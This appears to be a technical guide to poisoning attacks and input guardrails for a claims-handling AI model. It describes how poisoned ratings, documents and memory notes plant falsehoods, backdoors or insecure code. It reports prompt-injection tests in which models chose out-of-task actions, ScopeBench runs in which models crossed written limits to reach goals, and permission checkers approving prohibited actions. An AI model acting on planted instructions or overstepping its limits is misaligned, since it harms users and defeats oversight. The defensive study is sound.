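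A worked example shows why so few messages were enough. A word that appears in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones has a raw score of 0.17. After 101 attack messages, it appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.69. The same attack moves the score of a common word, which appears in 500 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, only from 0.20 to 0.23. The attack messages are 1% of the mail in both cases, but they make up 63% of the messages containing the rare word and only 4% of those containing the common one.

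Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, meant to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. When the attacker added 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 target messages. Such an attack could go unnoticed for much longer, since the rest of the user's mail would arrive normally.

### Poisoning through ratings

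The spam attacker writes the text that the filter learns from. A customer who rates a chatbot's replies has less control, because the model writes the replies and the customer supplies only a request and a thumbs up or down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, later revised) tested whether such requests and ratings could teach a model something false.

The attacker can reward a falsehood only after the model produces it, and the reward changes little if the model already produces it every time. The attacker therefore words the request so that the model gives a true or a false statement more or less at random, then approves the false ones. In trials of such requests, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

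The main experiments used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers trained it on 2,000 examples of feedback, of which 10% simulated the attacker's ratings and the rest came from a public collection. The training method, KTO, makes positively rated replies more likely and negatively rated ones less likely, while limiting how far the model departs from its earlier version.

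One target was an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false description over the true statement in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the target question in the rated requests. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

A model picking at random between two options would choose the false one about half the time, so the 51% result means the attack removed the model's preference for the truth without creating a clear preference for the falsehood. The 65% result shows a moderate preference for the false option.

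The effect on open questions was much weaker. When the researchers asked about the animal or about false financial news without offering options, the model went back to its earlier answers in every test with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false information in 16% of its answers. The training method can teach facts. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers. The falsehood seems to have remained tied to the unusual requests in which the model learned it.

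The result for insecure code was different. After training with the standard 2,000 examples, the model turned off an important security check in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks and chose the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than making it assert a new fact that contradicts what it knows. If so, the insurer should worry more about the code result than the imaginary animal result, because the assistant already pays the full price on some claims and bad ratings would only have to make it do so more often.

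The researchers also diluted the poisoned examples with more ordinary feedback. The model chose false financial headlines in 34% of two-option questions without any poisoned examples, 81% in the standard test with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 ordinary ones, and 73% with 100 among 10,000. Adding ordinary feedback therefore did little to remove the effect.

The attack was weaker under DPO, another common training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The reported effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. The effect on two-option questions was several times smaller than under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable. They acknowledge that they tested mainly one training method and a narrow range of content, and that commercial systems may have protections that the open models lack. The experiment put all the poisoned examples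 into a single training run, but a company that samples a small fraction of its users' ratings might select only a few from any one attacker.

### Learning without labels

In test-time adaptation, a system adapts to new inputs without ratings or correct answers. For example, an image classifier in a car might adjust to fog by treating its own most likely answers as correct. The claims assistant does something similar when it trains on its own unreviewed payments.

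*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li et al., 2024) argues that earlier studies, which found such systems extremely vulnerable, gave the attacker too much power. In this paper, the attacker knows the original model but can't see its current weights or other users' images, and has to submit bad images while the system is in use. To follow the changing model, the attacker trains a stand-in on the system's answers to the attacker's own images. The attacker then alters images so that the system will learn badly from them, while keeping the model's internal features for them close to those for normal images.

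The main tests used small photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. Without adaptation, the classifier got 43.8% of them wrong. Adaptation lowered this to about 20% or less if nobody attacked. The table gives the error rate on other users' images under the more harmful of the researchers' two attacks:

| Adaptation method | No attack | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
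|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TENT | about 20% | 39.2% | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| EATA | about 18% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 45.2% |
| SAR | about 19% | 19.9% | 21.3% | 26.8% |

TENT makes the model more confident in its own answers. With 20% of the images poisoned, it did worse than a model that never adapted. EATA and SAR leave out some of the inputs most likely to mislead them, which helped considerably when 10% of the images were poisoned. CoTTA and ROID combine new weights with older ones. Their error rates rose by less than 3 percentage points even with half the images poisoned at regular intervals.

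The protection was weaker on a harder set of images with many more categories. When the attacker concentrated the bad images in a short period, CoTTA's error rate rose from 62.5% to 72.4%, and ROID's from 50.4% to 59.8%. Half of all traffic is more than most attackers could supply, so the 10% column is a better guide to ordinary risk. But 10% poisoning still nearly doubled TENT's errors, under limits that Su and colleagues intended to be realistic.

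### Corrupted notes

The assistant's stored notes need a separate calculation because it uses only a few of them at a time instead of averaging them all. Suppose it holds 50,000 notes on past cases and retrieves the five most similar ones for each new claim. Three garbled messages each leave a note that recommends replacing the suitcase when a wheel breaks. These notes are only 0.006% of the collection, but if all three are among the five retrieved for the next wheel claim, they are 60% of the notes that the assistant uses to decide it.

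Adding another 50,000 notes about phones and water damage would halve the overall share of bad notes without changing what the assistant retrieves for a wheel. Adding good notes about wheels might push the bad ones out of the top five. Unlike an error in the running average, which fades with time, a bad note has the same effect until someone deletes it or better matches displace it. Bad notes can also multiply if the assistant writes a new note after each payment and repeats the old mistake.

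Gipiškis and colleagues report that a small amount of false text can be enough, which suggests that the model may often follow the three bad notes. To measure how often, the insurer can plant one, three and five bad notes in a copy of the memory, rerun its wheel claims, and count the changed decisions. It should repeat the test with other luggage claims to see how widely the notes are retrieved. This takes less computation than testing the nightly update because it requires no training.

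### Number or share

In the steady mix, the running average depends on the share of bad inputs. Bad claims of 1,000 hold the average at 150 if they make up 5.6% of all claims, which is 556 out of 10,000 or 1,111 out of 20,000. This suggests that a larger system with more honest data should be harder to poison, but experiments with language models have found almost the opposite.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in documents meant to teach a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase. In this case the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack worked equally well at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and it failed with 100. The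 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share about 20 times smaller.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger in more than 80% of cases, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A curve the researchers fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data would require only about five more poisoned examples, though they caution that other formulas might also fit.

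The results differ from the running average because every honest claim pulls the average back towards 100, whereas almost no honest document contains the trigger phrase. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the honest data about what else to do when the phrase appears. Hillel and colleagues explain their dilution result similarly, suggesting that ordinary feedback can't cancel the false claim because it is mostly unrelated to it.

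A running average behaves the same way if the insurer keeps a separate one for each type of damage. Six bad claims for broken wheels push the wheel average past 150 whether the insurer handles 100 or 100,000 phone claims in the meantime. The effect depends on the share of bad inputs among those that affect the same part of the system. SpamBayes fits this account, since the attack changed rare words far more than common ones. The image classifiers may fit it too, because TENT adjusts a few settings that affect every image, so ordinary images can counteract bad ones. But in those tests the number and share of bad images rose together, so the results can't separate their effects.

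If this account is right, a few relevant corrections should also do more than a large amount of unrelated good data. Two experiments suggest that they do, though the comparison is rough because the models, behaviours and training methods differed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B that made it answer harmful requests, then continued training on harmless examples. The backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 of them. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English reduced the success rate to below 30%.

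The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. Increasing the learning rate sixteenfold reduced it from 90 to 20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In fine-tuning, poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout the data. The effect of those at the beginning mostly wore off, and those at the end worked only if there were enough of them and the learning rate had not already fallen close to zero. Putting many in the same batch (the group of examples used for a single update) made each one less effective, possibly because the model took fewer separate steps towards the bad behaviour. For a system that updates nightly, 20 bad examples a night for ten nights could therefore be worse than 200 in one night.

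The behaviour that the bad input is meant to produce makes an even larger difference. In Hillel and colleagues' tests, 2,000 poisoned ratings failed to make a model assert a false fact in open answers, but a few hundred were enough to change the code it wrote. The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more. They also found that later training against the unwanted behaviour removed much of the effect, at least in the models they tested.

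An accidental fault can create something like a trigger. The gateway cuts messages short, and few correct examples break off mid-word. If the assistant often pays the only price left in a truncated message, the nightly update may teach it to do so whenever a message breaks off, and thousands of complete messages would do little to correct this. The insurer would add about five of these mistaken examples every night at the error rate from the paired-input test.

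### Measuring the effect on a copy

The insurer can estimate how far bad input would move its own system by running the update on a copy. It chooses one error, such as paying the full price for a broken wheel, and prepares sets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples of it. For each set, it mixes the examples into the same night's training data and runs the usual update from the same saved version. It also runs the update several times with no bad examples, to measure how much the results vary by chance.

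The test claims for each new version should include complete wheel claims, wheel claims that are cut off partway, other luggage claims and unrelated claims. If the assistant gets only the cut-off claims wrong, it has learned something like a backdoor, and its average accuracy will look normal. If it also gets other luggage claims wrong, each bad example costs the insurer much more. The insurer can estimate the cost of one error as it did for single decisions, then multiply it by the number of similar claims that arrive before anyone corrects the system.

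Repeating the test with twice as much honest data shows whether the number of bad examples or their share of the data matters more for this error. The extra data offers protection if it now takes 60 bad examples to produce the same effect, but not if 30 still do. Another week of clean updates on the copy shows how quickly the error fades. If 30 bad examples are enough and five arrive each night, the insurer has six nights to notice that its gateway is broken.

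## Restricting input to the system's purpose

The number of bad examples that reach the nightly update depends partly on what the insurer lets customers send. An assistant that accepts only claims for damaged belongings, in a known form, should receive fewer unexpected inputs than one that accepts any text and has to handle job applications, jokes and half-sentences. Restriction has several separate benefits, and a system can gain one without the others.

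### What restriction should achieve

A restricted system can make fewer kinds of error. In 2023 a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 after a user manipulated it into agreeing with any statement. A form for booking test drives would have had no field for such a request. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, include the incident among 52 in which a chatbot's output caused or could have caused harm.

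But restricting input may not prevent many errors, even if it rules out some kinds. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement discount, and that question was well within the chatbot's purpose. The suitcase overpayment was also a mistake on a proper claim. The insurer can estimate the benefit of restriction by sorting its past errors by whether the message fitted the system's purpose. If nine in ten costly errors came from proper claims, turning away everything else would prevent at most one in ten.

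Restriction also makes test results more informative, because live messages look more like the tested ones. Let $e$ be the error rate measured on familiar messages and $o$ the share of live messages unlike anything in the test. Nobody knows how the assistant handles the unfamiliar ones, so its true error rate lies somewhere between

$$(1-o)e \quad\text{and}\quad (1-o)e + o.$$

With $e$ at 2% and $o$ at 5%, the range is 1.9% to 6.9%. Reducing $o$ to 0.5% narrows it to 2.0–2.5%, so the insurer knows much more about the assistant, even if the assistant is no better than before.

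Restricting input should also make odd inputs easier to notice. In free text, 380 could be a price, a room number or part of a policy number, but it stands out in a field for wheel repair costs, where the usual figure is about 40. Ganguly et al. (2026) provide some support from a related problem. In *Trust the Typical*, they trained a detector only on safe text, and it raised up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models. But the detector learned what safe text looks like in general, so a similar gain for one company's claims is plausible but not established.

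Finally, limits on input restrict how much each message can influence the system, as the cap of 200 did for the running average. They work best for numbers, since a range limit can't make a misleading note in the assistant's memory less misleading.

These restrictions don't stop false input that fits the purpose, such as the $180 invoice for an invented repair. A fraudster can even use a published list of required fields to learn what to fill in. Some systems can't restrict their input much. A spam filter has to read whatever arrives, so SpamBayes could not have avoided the dictionary attack by accepting only certain kinds of email.

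### Writing the input specification

The statement of intended purpose becomes an input specification once two people can apply it to the same message and reach the same answer. For the claims assistant, it could begin: "The assistant decides claims from current policyholders for the repair or replacement of belongings damaged by accident. It pays up to $500 per claim." Customers may make three requests: start a claim, add information to an open claim, or ask how a claim is progressing. A new claim must then meet these rules:

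| Field | Accepted | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy number | Matches an active policy | Ask once, then staff |
| Item | One item of a covered type | Staff |
| Date of damage | Within the policy period, not in the future | Ask once, then staff |
| Purpose of payment | Repair or replacement | Ask once, then staff |
| Amount claimed | Above $0 and up to $500 | Ask if missing or negative; staff if higher |
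| Original price | Optional; never a substitute for the amount claimed | Leave blank |
| Invoice | Readable, dated no earlier than the damage, total equal to the amount claimed | Ask once, then staff |
| Language | English or Spanish, the two the insurer has tested | Staff who read the language |

The amount claimed and the original price have separate rows because of the suitcase claim. Under these rules, the garbled message contains an original price but no amount claimed, so the assistant should ask for the amount. The specification also separates claims that the insurer doesn't cover from claims that the assistant may not decide. A $900 claim belongs to the second group, so the assistant should not tell the customer that it is invalid.

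Borderline cases need written answers, preferably with examples. The insurer might receive a claim without an invoice because a neighbour repaired the suitcase for cash, a claim written by a daughter for her father in hospital, or a phone claim that also asks for help with a job application. It might send the first two to staff, and process the phone claim while declining the other request. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule in its instructions for a hotel-booking assistant, which should ignore the unrelated part of a mixed message and answer the rest.

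To find more such cases, two staff members can separately sort the same 200 recent messages. Each disagreement points to a rule that is missing or unclear.

The specification must also include a default rule for messages it doesn't otherwise cover, or their handling will be left to the language model. Anything that might be a claim should go to staff. Messages about other business can receive a fixed reply with the right department's address, and spam needs no reply. None of these messages should enter the nightly update. Stanley and Lettie warn that users may resent having a query rejected, and recommend explaining the reason and the next step.

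### Why the rules must be explicit

A study from November 2026 suggests that writing down even obvious rules matters a great deal. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined three coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software and run commands. In each agent, a separate permission checker, also based on a language model, can approve or block actions in place of the user.

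The agents carried out 128 tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs, and an answer key listed the objects they were allowed to change. The requests often left out a rule. One asked an agent to delete old files without saying that it could delete only the user's own. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the answer key prohibited. Of the 143 prohibited actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

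The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again:

| Product | Prohibited actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the checkers no longer relied on guesses, whereas making a checker stricter usually reduces one kind and increases the other. Stronger models were not a substitute for the rules. A stronger checker for Codex approved 82 of 84 prohibited actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. With a stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of checking, which the product treats as a block. The stronger model also raised Claude Code's false blocks from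 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

A checker also needs the facts that its rules refer to. In a common test across nine models, checkers with explicit rules still approved 9% of prohibited actions. This fell to 2% when they also received the output of the agent's earlier commands, and to 1% with the current details of each object. Without the rules, the same information hardly changed the share of prohibited actions they approved. The insurer's checker can't apply a rule that damage must fall within the policy period if it receives only "pay $40 on claim 8812".

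A checker may recognise a violation and still approve it. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 prohibited actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A claims checker might similarly approve a $20 payment for an uncovered item, so the specification should state that a small amount does not make a payment permissible.

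When the agents repeated all the tasks with explicit rules, they proposed no prohibited actions in 384 runs. Codex left the system in the correct final state in 99% of tasks, up from 34%, and Claude Code in 94%, up from 25%. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because of unrelated failures.

These results are probably better than the insurer can expect. Yang and colleagues took complete and correct rules from the answer key and did not test partial or mistaken ones. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, which makes missing rules look more important than they might be in ordinary work. The study also involved nobody trying to deceive the checkers.

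### Forms and closed lists

The strictest way to enforce the specification is a form with a schema, which defines the permitted fields, types and ranges so that ordinary software can check the input. A customer can't put a request for career advice in a date field. The form also makes the customer, who knows which amount is which, enter the price of the suitcase and the cost of the repair separately.

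Much of this protection disappears if customers write freely and a language model fills in the fields. The model may put 380 under "amount claimed", which passes the basic checks because it is a positive number below 500. A schema guarantees the format of the model's output, but not that it matches what the customer meant. If the insurer wants to keep email claims, the assistant can send the completed fields back for the customer to correct before it pays anything. A "what happened" box is still useful on the form, as long as its text can't change the amount.

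A closed list of requests is a somewhat looser restriction. Customers write in their own words, and the system matches each message to one of a fixed set of requests, each with its own procedure or prepared answer. A language model can help with the matching but can't add a new kind of request. The remaining risk is a wrong match, such as cancelling a policy when the customer wanted to cancel a claim, so the system should ask for confirmation before doing anything hard to reverse.

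Stanley and Lettie suggest a mixed design, with prepared answers for high-stakes questions and generated answers for the rest. This would have suited questions about Air Canada's discount policy. But somebody has to write the prepared answers and predict which questions are high-stakes, and they will probably miss some.

### Limits on tools and permissions

When customers must be able to write freely, the insurer can still restrict what the assistant does with their messages. The payment service can reject any payment that exceeds $500 or goes to an account that doesn't belong to the policyholder, regardless of the language model's output.

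*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, October 2026) measured the effect of such limits separately from the model's behaviour. It used 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each one, a model worked on an ordinary task and read a text containing a malicious instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a file that contained an instruction to delete it. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request once, then submitted the same request to four versions of the service. One version accepted any action from a user with valid credentials, and the other three also checked whether the task permitted the action on that file, event, message or account.

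Five small models chose an action outside their task 2,054 times in 6,393 decisions, or about a third of the time. With broad credentials, the service carried out 1,649 of these actions, and most or all of the others failed for unrelated reasons. With any of the three restricted versions, it carried out none of them and blocked no permitted requests. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly built check should let none through. The more useful finding is that the models chose prohibited actions this often and only the service prevented the consequences.

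The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might be harder to mislead. Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions by hand for each task, so the experiment doesn't show how to derive them from a customer's message. A smaller test used six tasks from an existing benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad credentials and in none with restricted ones. The agent completed the user's task in only 5 of the runs with broad credentials and 6 of those with restricted ones, too few to show whether restrictions make an agent less useful.

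Permissions also don't prevent mistakes within their limits. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot tests, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and fixed permissions allowed it. They would also allow the $380 suitcase payment. The insurer can add rules that depend on its records, such as one payment per claim and no payment above the invoice total. The invoice rule would have stopped the suitcase error if the customer had attached the $40 invoice.

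### Training for a narrow task

Another option is to fine-tune the model to handle only the intended task. This can make the model refuse fewer off-purpose requests, even though putting the restriction in the weights seems stricter than giving the model instructions. Lei and colleagues trained two open models on 2,000 examples from ten invented assistants. Half were valid requests, and half were off-purpose requests paired with a fixed refusal. After training, Gemma-3 27B refused 54% of plain off-purpose questions, down from 94%, and the much smaller Qwen-3 4B refused 3%, down from 60%.

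The training examples may explain part of the failure. For valid requests, the researchers used answers that each model had given without any instructions about its role, and training on these answers may have taught the models to answer questions in general. The researchers also trained one model to respect ten different purposes, while the insurer has only one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning for a single task, but it shows why the insurer should test a fine-tuned model for refusals as well as for correct claims. If an assistant updates itself every night, later updates can also weaken the restriction.

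### Written instructions and OffTopicEval

The easiest and least strict method is to put the specification in the system prompt, the instructions that a language model receives before the customer's message. *OffTopicEval* measures how well this works. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and ran them on 20 open models. Each prompt contained the assistant's role, what it could and could not do, rules against manipulation, and a standard reply to requests outside that scope.

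Every assistant received three kinds of English question, and translations into Chinese and Hindi:

- 50 valid requests, which a language model wrote and three people checked;
- 3,351 plain off-purpose questions from a multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as anatomy and law;
- the same 3,351 questions after another model had disguised them as work for that assistant.

Someone could disguise a chemistry question to the claims assistant by asking which "damage code" to select and listing the possible answers as codes. They could also add pressure, such as a warning that a refusal would break an audit. Such disguises look more like the work of a determined attacker than of a confused customer.

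Lei and colleagues' summary says that models failed to refuse 12.24% of plain questions and 70.72% of disguised ones. Their detailed English results show that the second figure is the increase in percentage points, not the failure rate. Three large models failed on an average of 12.24% of plain questions and 82.96% of disguised ones. Across the 12 models in the main comparison, the average failure rates were 30.3% for plain questions and 74.2% for disguised ones.

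The benchmark also gives each model a combined score, the harmonic mean of its acceptance rate for valid requests, $A$, and its average refusal rate for the two kinds of off-purpose question, $R$:

$$\frac{2AR}{A+R}.$$

Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of valid requests and refused 99.32% of plain off-purpose questions, but only 28.70% of disguised ones. Its average refusal rate is 64.01%, and its score is 77.77, one of the best among the open models. A model that accepted every valid request and refused every plain off-purpose question, but never refused a disguised one, would still score 66.7.

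These are the English results for some of the open models and, in the last four rows, commercial ones:

| Model | Valid requests accepted | Plain questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
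| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |

Mistral scores slightly higher than Qwen but would be a much worse choice for the insurer. Suppose 9,700 of the day's 10,000 messages are valid, 290 are plainly off purpose and 10 are disguised. At these rates, Mistral would reject about 2,600 valid messages and Qwen about 90. Mistral would catch six or seven more off-purpose messages than Qwen.

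The valid requests were also unusually clear, because Lei and colleagues kept only those that all three checkers considered valid. Real customers also send borderline cases, so the insurer should expect more false rejections than the table shows.

In a test of a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused off-purpose questions less often after it had answered a disguised one in the same conversation. Its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-purpose questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. The insurer should therefore start each claim in a fresh conversation.

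The effect of reasoning is less clear than Lei and colleagues suggest. They conclude that reasoning makes models easier to mislead. Qwen-3 32B refused only 4% of disguised questions with reasoning on, compared with 17% with it off. But at two sizes for which Qwen offers separate reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning model did much better. At 30B, the reasoning model refused 93% of disguised questions, while the non-reasoning model refused 24%.

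### Making instructions work better

Lists of permitted and forbidden requests had less effect than one might expect. Lei and colleagues started with only the introduction of their prompts and added the other parts one at a time, testing each version. Llama-3.3 70B refused 33% of plain off-purpose questions once the role, the permitted requests and the forbidden ones had been added. Adding the fifth part, which in the sample bank prompt contains the rules against manipulation, raised this to 73%, and adding the standard reply raised it to 85%. The examples and summary then reduced it to 71%. Longer prompts also made some models reject more valid requests. Mistral 24B accepted 91% of valid requests with only the introduction and 72% with the full prompt.

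Two instructions added after the customer's message helped more. One was to return to the system prompt, and the other was to restate the question in its shortest form. Both also required the model to state before answering whether it would respond, which may account for some of the improvement.

The reminder raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and its score by 41 points, with almost no loss of valid requests. It raised Qwen-3 30B's score by 27 points. Restating the question raised scores by 23 points for Llama and 17 for Phi-4, a 15B model. GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions rose from 63% to about 74% with either method.

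The same reminder made other models reject many more valid requests. Gemma-3 27B's acceptance rate for valid requests fell from 74% to 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 97% to 57%. The insurer would need to test the reminder with the exact model it uses. It should also use a restated message only to judge whether the request fits the system's purpose, and decide the claim from the original message, because a short restatement could easily drop an amount or a date.

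*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method that changes how the model generates text instead of adding instructions. It compares the model's scores for possible next words under the intended system prompt and under a default one, then amplifies the difference. This raised refusals on *OffTopicEval* by up to 45 percentage points. A higher refusal rate is only useful if valid requests still get through, so anyone who adopts the method should measure both. The method needs access to the model's word scores, so it is most practical for a company that runs an open model itself.

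The commercial models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models may do better, but *ScopeBench*, a pilot study from September 2026, gives reason for caution. It asked eight models to break into computer systems as security tests, within written limits. When the models could reach the goal only by crossing those limits, they crossed them in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Models with very similar skills differed considerably in how well they kept to the limits.

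Yang and colleagues' agents, by contrast, proposed no prohibited actions once they had explicit rules. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The coding agents could finish their work within the rules, but the models in *ScopeBench* had to choose between the rules and the goal. A claims assistant faces a similar choice if its instructions require it to resolve every claim and a customer demands a payment the policy doesn't allow. Its instructions should therefore define a referral to staff as a successful result.

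### The costs of restriction

Every restriction turns away some valid messages, and the cost depends heavily on whether the system sends them to staff or refuses them. Suppose the new rules turn away 1% of the 9,700 valid messages, or 97 a day. At the earlier prices of $6 for a needless referral and $120 for refusing a valid claim, sending them to staff costs $582 a day and refusing them costs $11,640.

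In the paired-input test, the immediate harm was about $4 per damaged message, or $400 a day at 100 damaged messages a day. Even if the rules prevented all of that harm, the savings would not cover the cost of the 97 referrals. The rules would be worthwhile only if they also prevented enough harm from the nightly update to make up the difference. Otherwise the insurer should look for a cheaper rule, such as asking customers to confirm the amount.

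The overall false rejection rate can also be much lower than the rate for a particular group. If 200 of the day's valid messages come from people writing in a second language and the rules reject 60 of them, the overall rate is only 0.6%, but the rate for this group is 30%. *OffTopicEval* reports differences between languages. Mistral 24B accepted 73% of valid requests in English and 49% in Hindi, and Qwen-3 30B accepted 85% and 71%. In a separate run, the reminder about the system prompt reduced Mistral's acceptance rate in Hindi from 67% to 19%.

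People with unusual but valid cases have a similar problem in every language. The customer whose neighbour repaired the suitcase has an honest claim but no invoice. A form that requires an invoice gives that customer a reason to give up or invent one. Each form should have an "I don't have this" option that leads to a person. The insurer should also count the customers who abandon the form, since they won't appear in its records of rejected claims.

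Input restrictions also have to be kept up to date. If the insurer starts to cover electric bicycles, it has to change the form, the list of requests, the payment permissions and the system prompt, and perhaps retrain the model. If it forgets the permissions, the assistant will accept bicycle claims and then fail to pay them. Recording the specification's version number in each component makes such mismatches easier to find.

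Someone also needs to read a sample of the diverted messages every month. A growing number of valid ones suggests that the specification has not kept up with customers' needs. The insurer should keep these messages, because they may be its only examples of a new kind of claim when it decides to accept that kind.

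## Building the guardrail that rejects bad input

The guardrail checks each new message against the input specification, usually in several steps. The fastest checks should run first, so that a message that fails one of them can be rejected without running the slower ones. Simple checks also make it possible to give the customer an exact reason for the rejection, such as a missing invoice date.

| Check | Example of a message it stops | Added delay |
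|---|---|---|
| Parsing and schema | A form with no amount claimed | A few milliseconds |
| Range and consistency | An invoice older than the damage | A few milliseconds, more with a records search |
| Similarity to valid messages | A sales pitch | Hundredths of a second |
| Trained classifier | A request for a cover letter that mentions a broken laptop | About 0.03 seconds |
| Language model as judge | A claim for a borrowed camera, which the policy covers only in some cases | About 0.4 to 1 second |

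The delays in the first three rows are rough estimates. Every check also adds false rejections. If five checks each reject 1% of valid messages and their errors are independent, together they reject $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%. A check that catches almost nothing the others miss is therefore worth removing.

### Parsing, ranges and consistency

Parsing turns a message into the fields of the specification. On a form, the customer has already done this. For an email, a language model can propose a value for each field and copy out the words that support it, and ordinary software can check that those words occur in the message. This check wouldn't stop the model from entering 380 as the amount claimed for the suitcase, because the words "suitcase cost 380 new" do occur in the message. A simple rule could prevent this error by sending any amount next to "new" or "bought for" to staff.

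Range checks test one field, and consistency checks compare several. Both should separate impossible values from unusual ones. A repair cost of minus $40 is impossible, so the assistant can ask for it again. A wheel repair for $380 is only unusual, so it should go to staff, who may find that the suitcase is expensive. The limits shouldn't come from statistics that the nightly update changes, because a run of bad claims would then raise the average and the limit with it.

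### Similarity to valid messages

A form can be complete and consistent while its text asks for something else entirely. To compare meanings, software can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine similarity,

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The guardrail diverts a message that is too far from every known valid claim.

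*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) tested two simple versions of this idea. Comparing a user's message with the assistant's instructions caught only 42% of off-topic messages, while comparing it with three on-topic and three off-topic examples caught 63%. The insurer may do better because it has thousands of old claims for comparison. But a similarity check can't stop the suitcase message, which looks much like any other luggage claim.

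### The GovTech classifier

Chua, Chan and Khoo developed a better check at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech. They wanted one that would work before an assistant's launch, when there are no user messages to train on, and they built it in three steps:

1. They defined misuse. A prompt is off-topic if it is "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt". They also listed difficult cases, such as very short, vague, multilingual and deliberately evasive prompts.
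2. They generated paired prompts. GPT-4o wrote system prompts for many invented assistants, with on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each. The researchers varied the subject, length and style, and added random seed words to make the text less repetitive. This produced more than 2 million pairs, about half of them off-topic, of which the experiments used only a small part.
3. They trained a classifier on examples containing a system prompt, a user prompt and a label, which was 1 for off-topic and 0 for on-topic. The classifier outputs the probability that a new pair is off-topic.

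The classifier needs both the system prompt and the user's prompt because a request for a Python program is off-topic for a health policy assistant but not for a programming tutor. Receiving both also means the same classifier can serve many assistants. If the insurer started covering electric bicycles, it could edit the system prompt without retraining the classifier.

The researchers tried two designs. A bi-encoder processes the two prompts separately before combining the results, which suits long system prompts. A cross-encoder joins the prompts into one text, so it can relate individual words in one to words in the other. The table compares both with simpler methods on 17,201 synthetic pairs:

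| Method | Off-topic prompts caught | Rejections that were right | On-topic prompts rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% | about 1% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 99% | about 1% |
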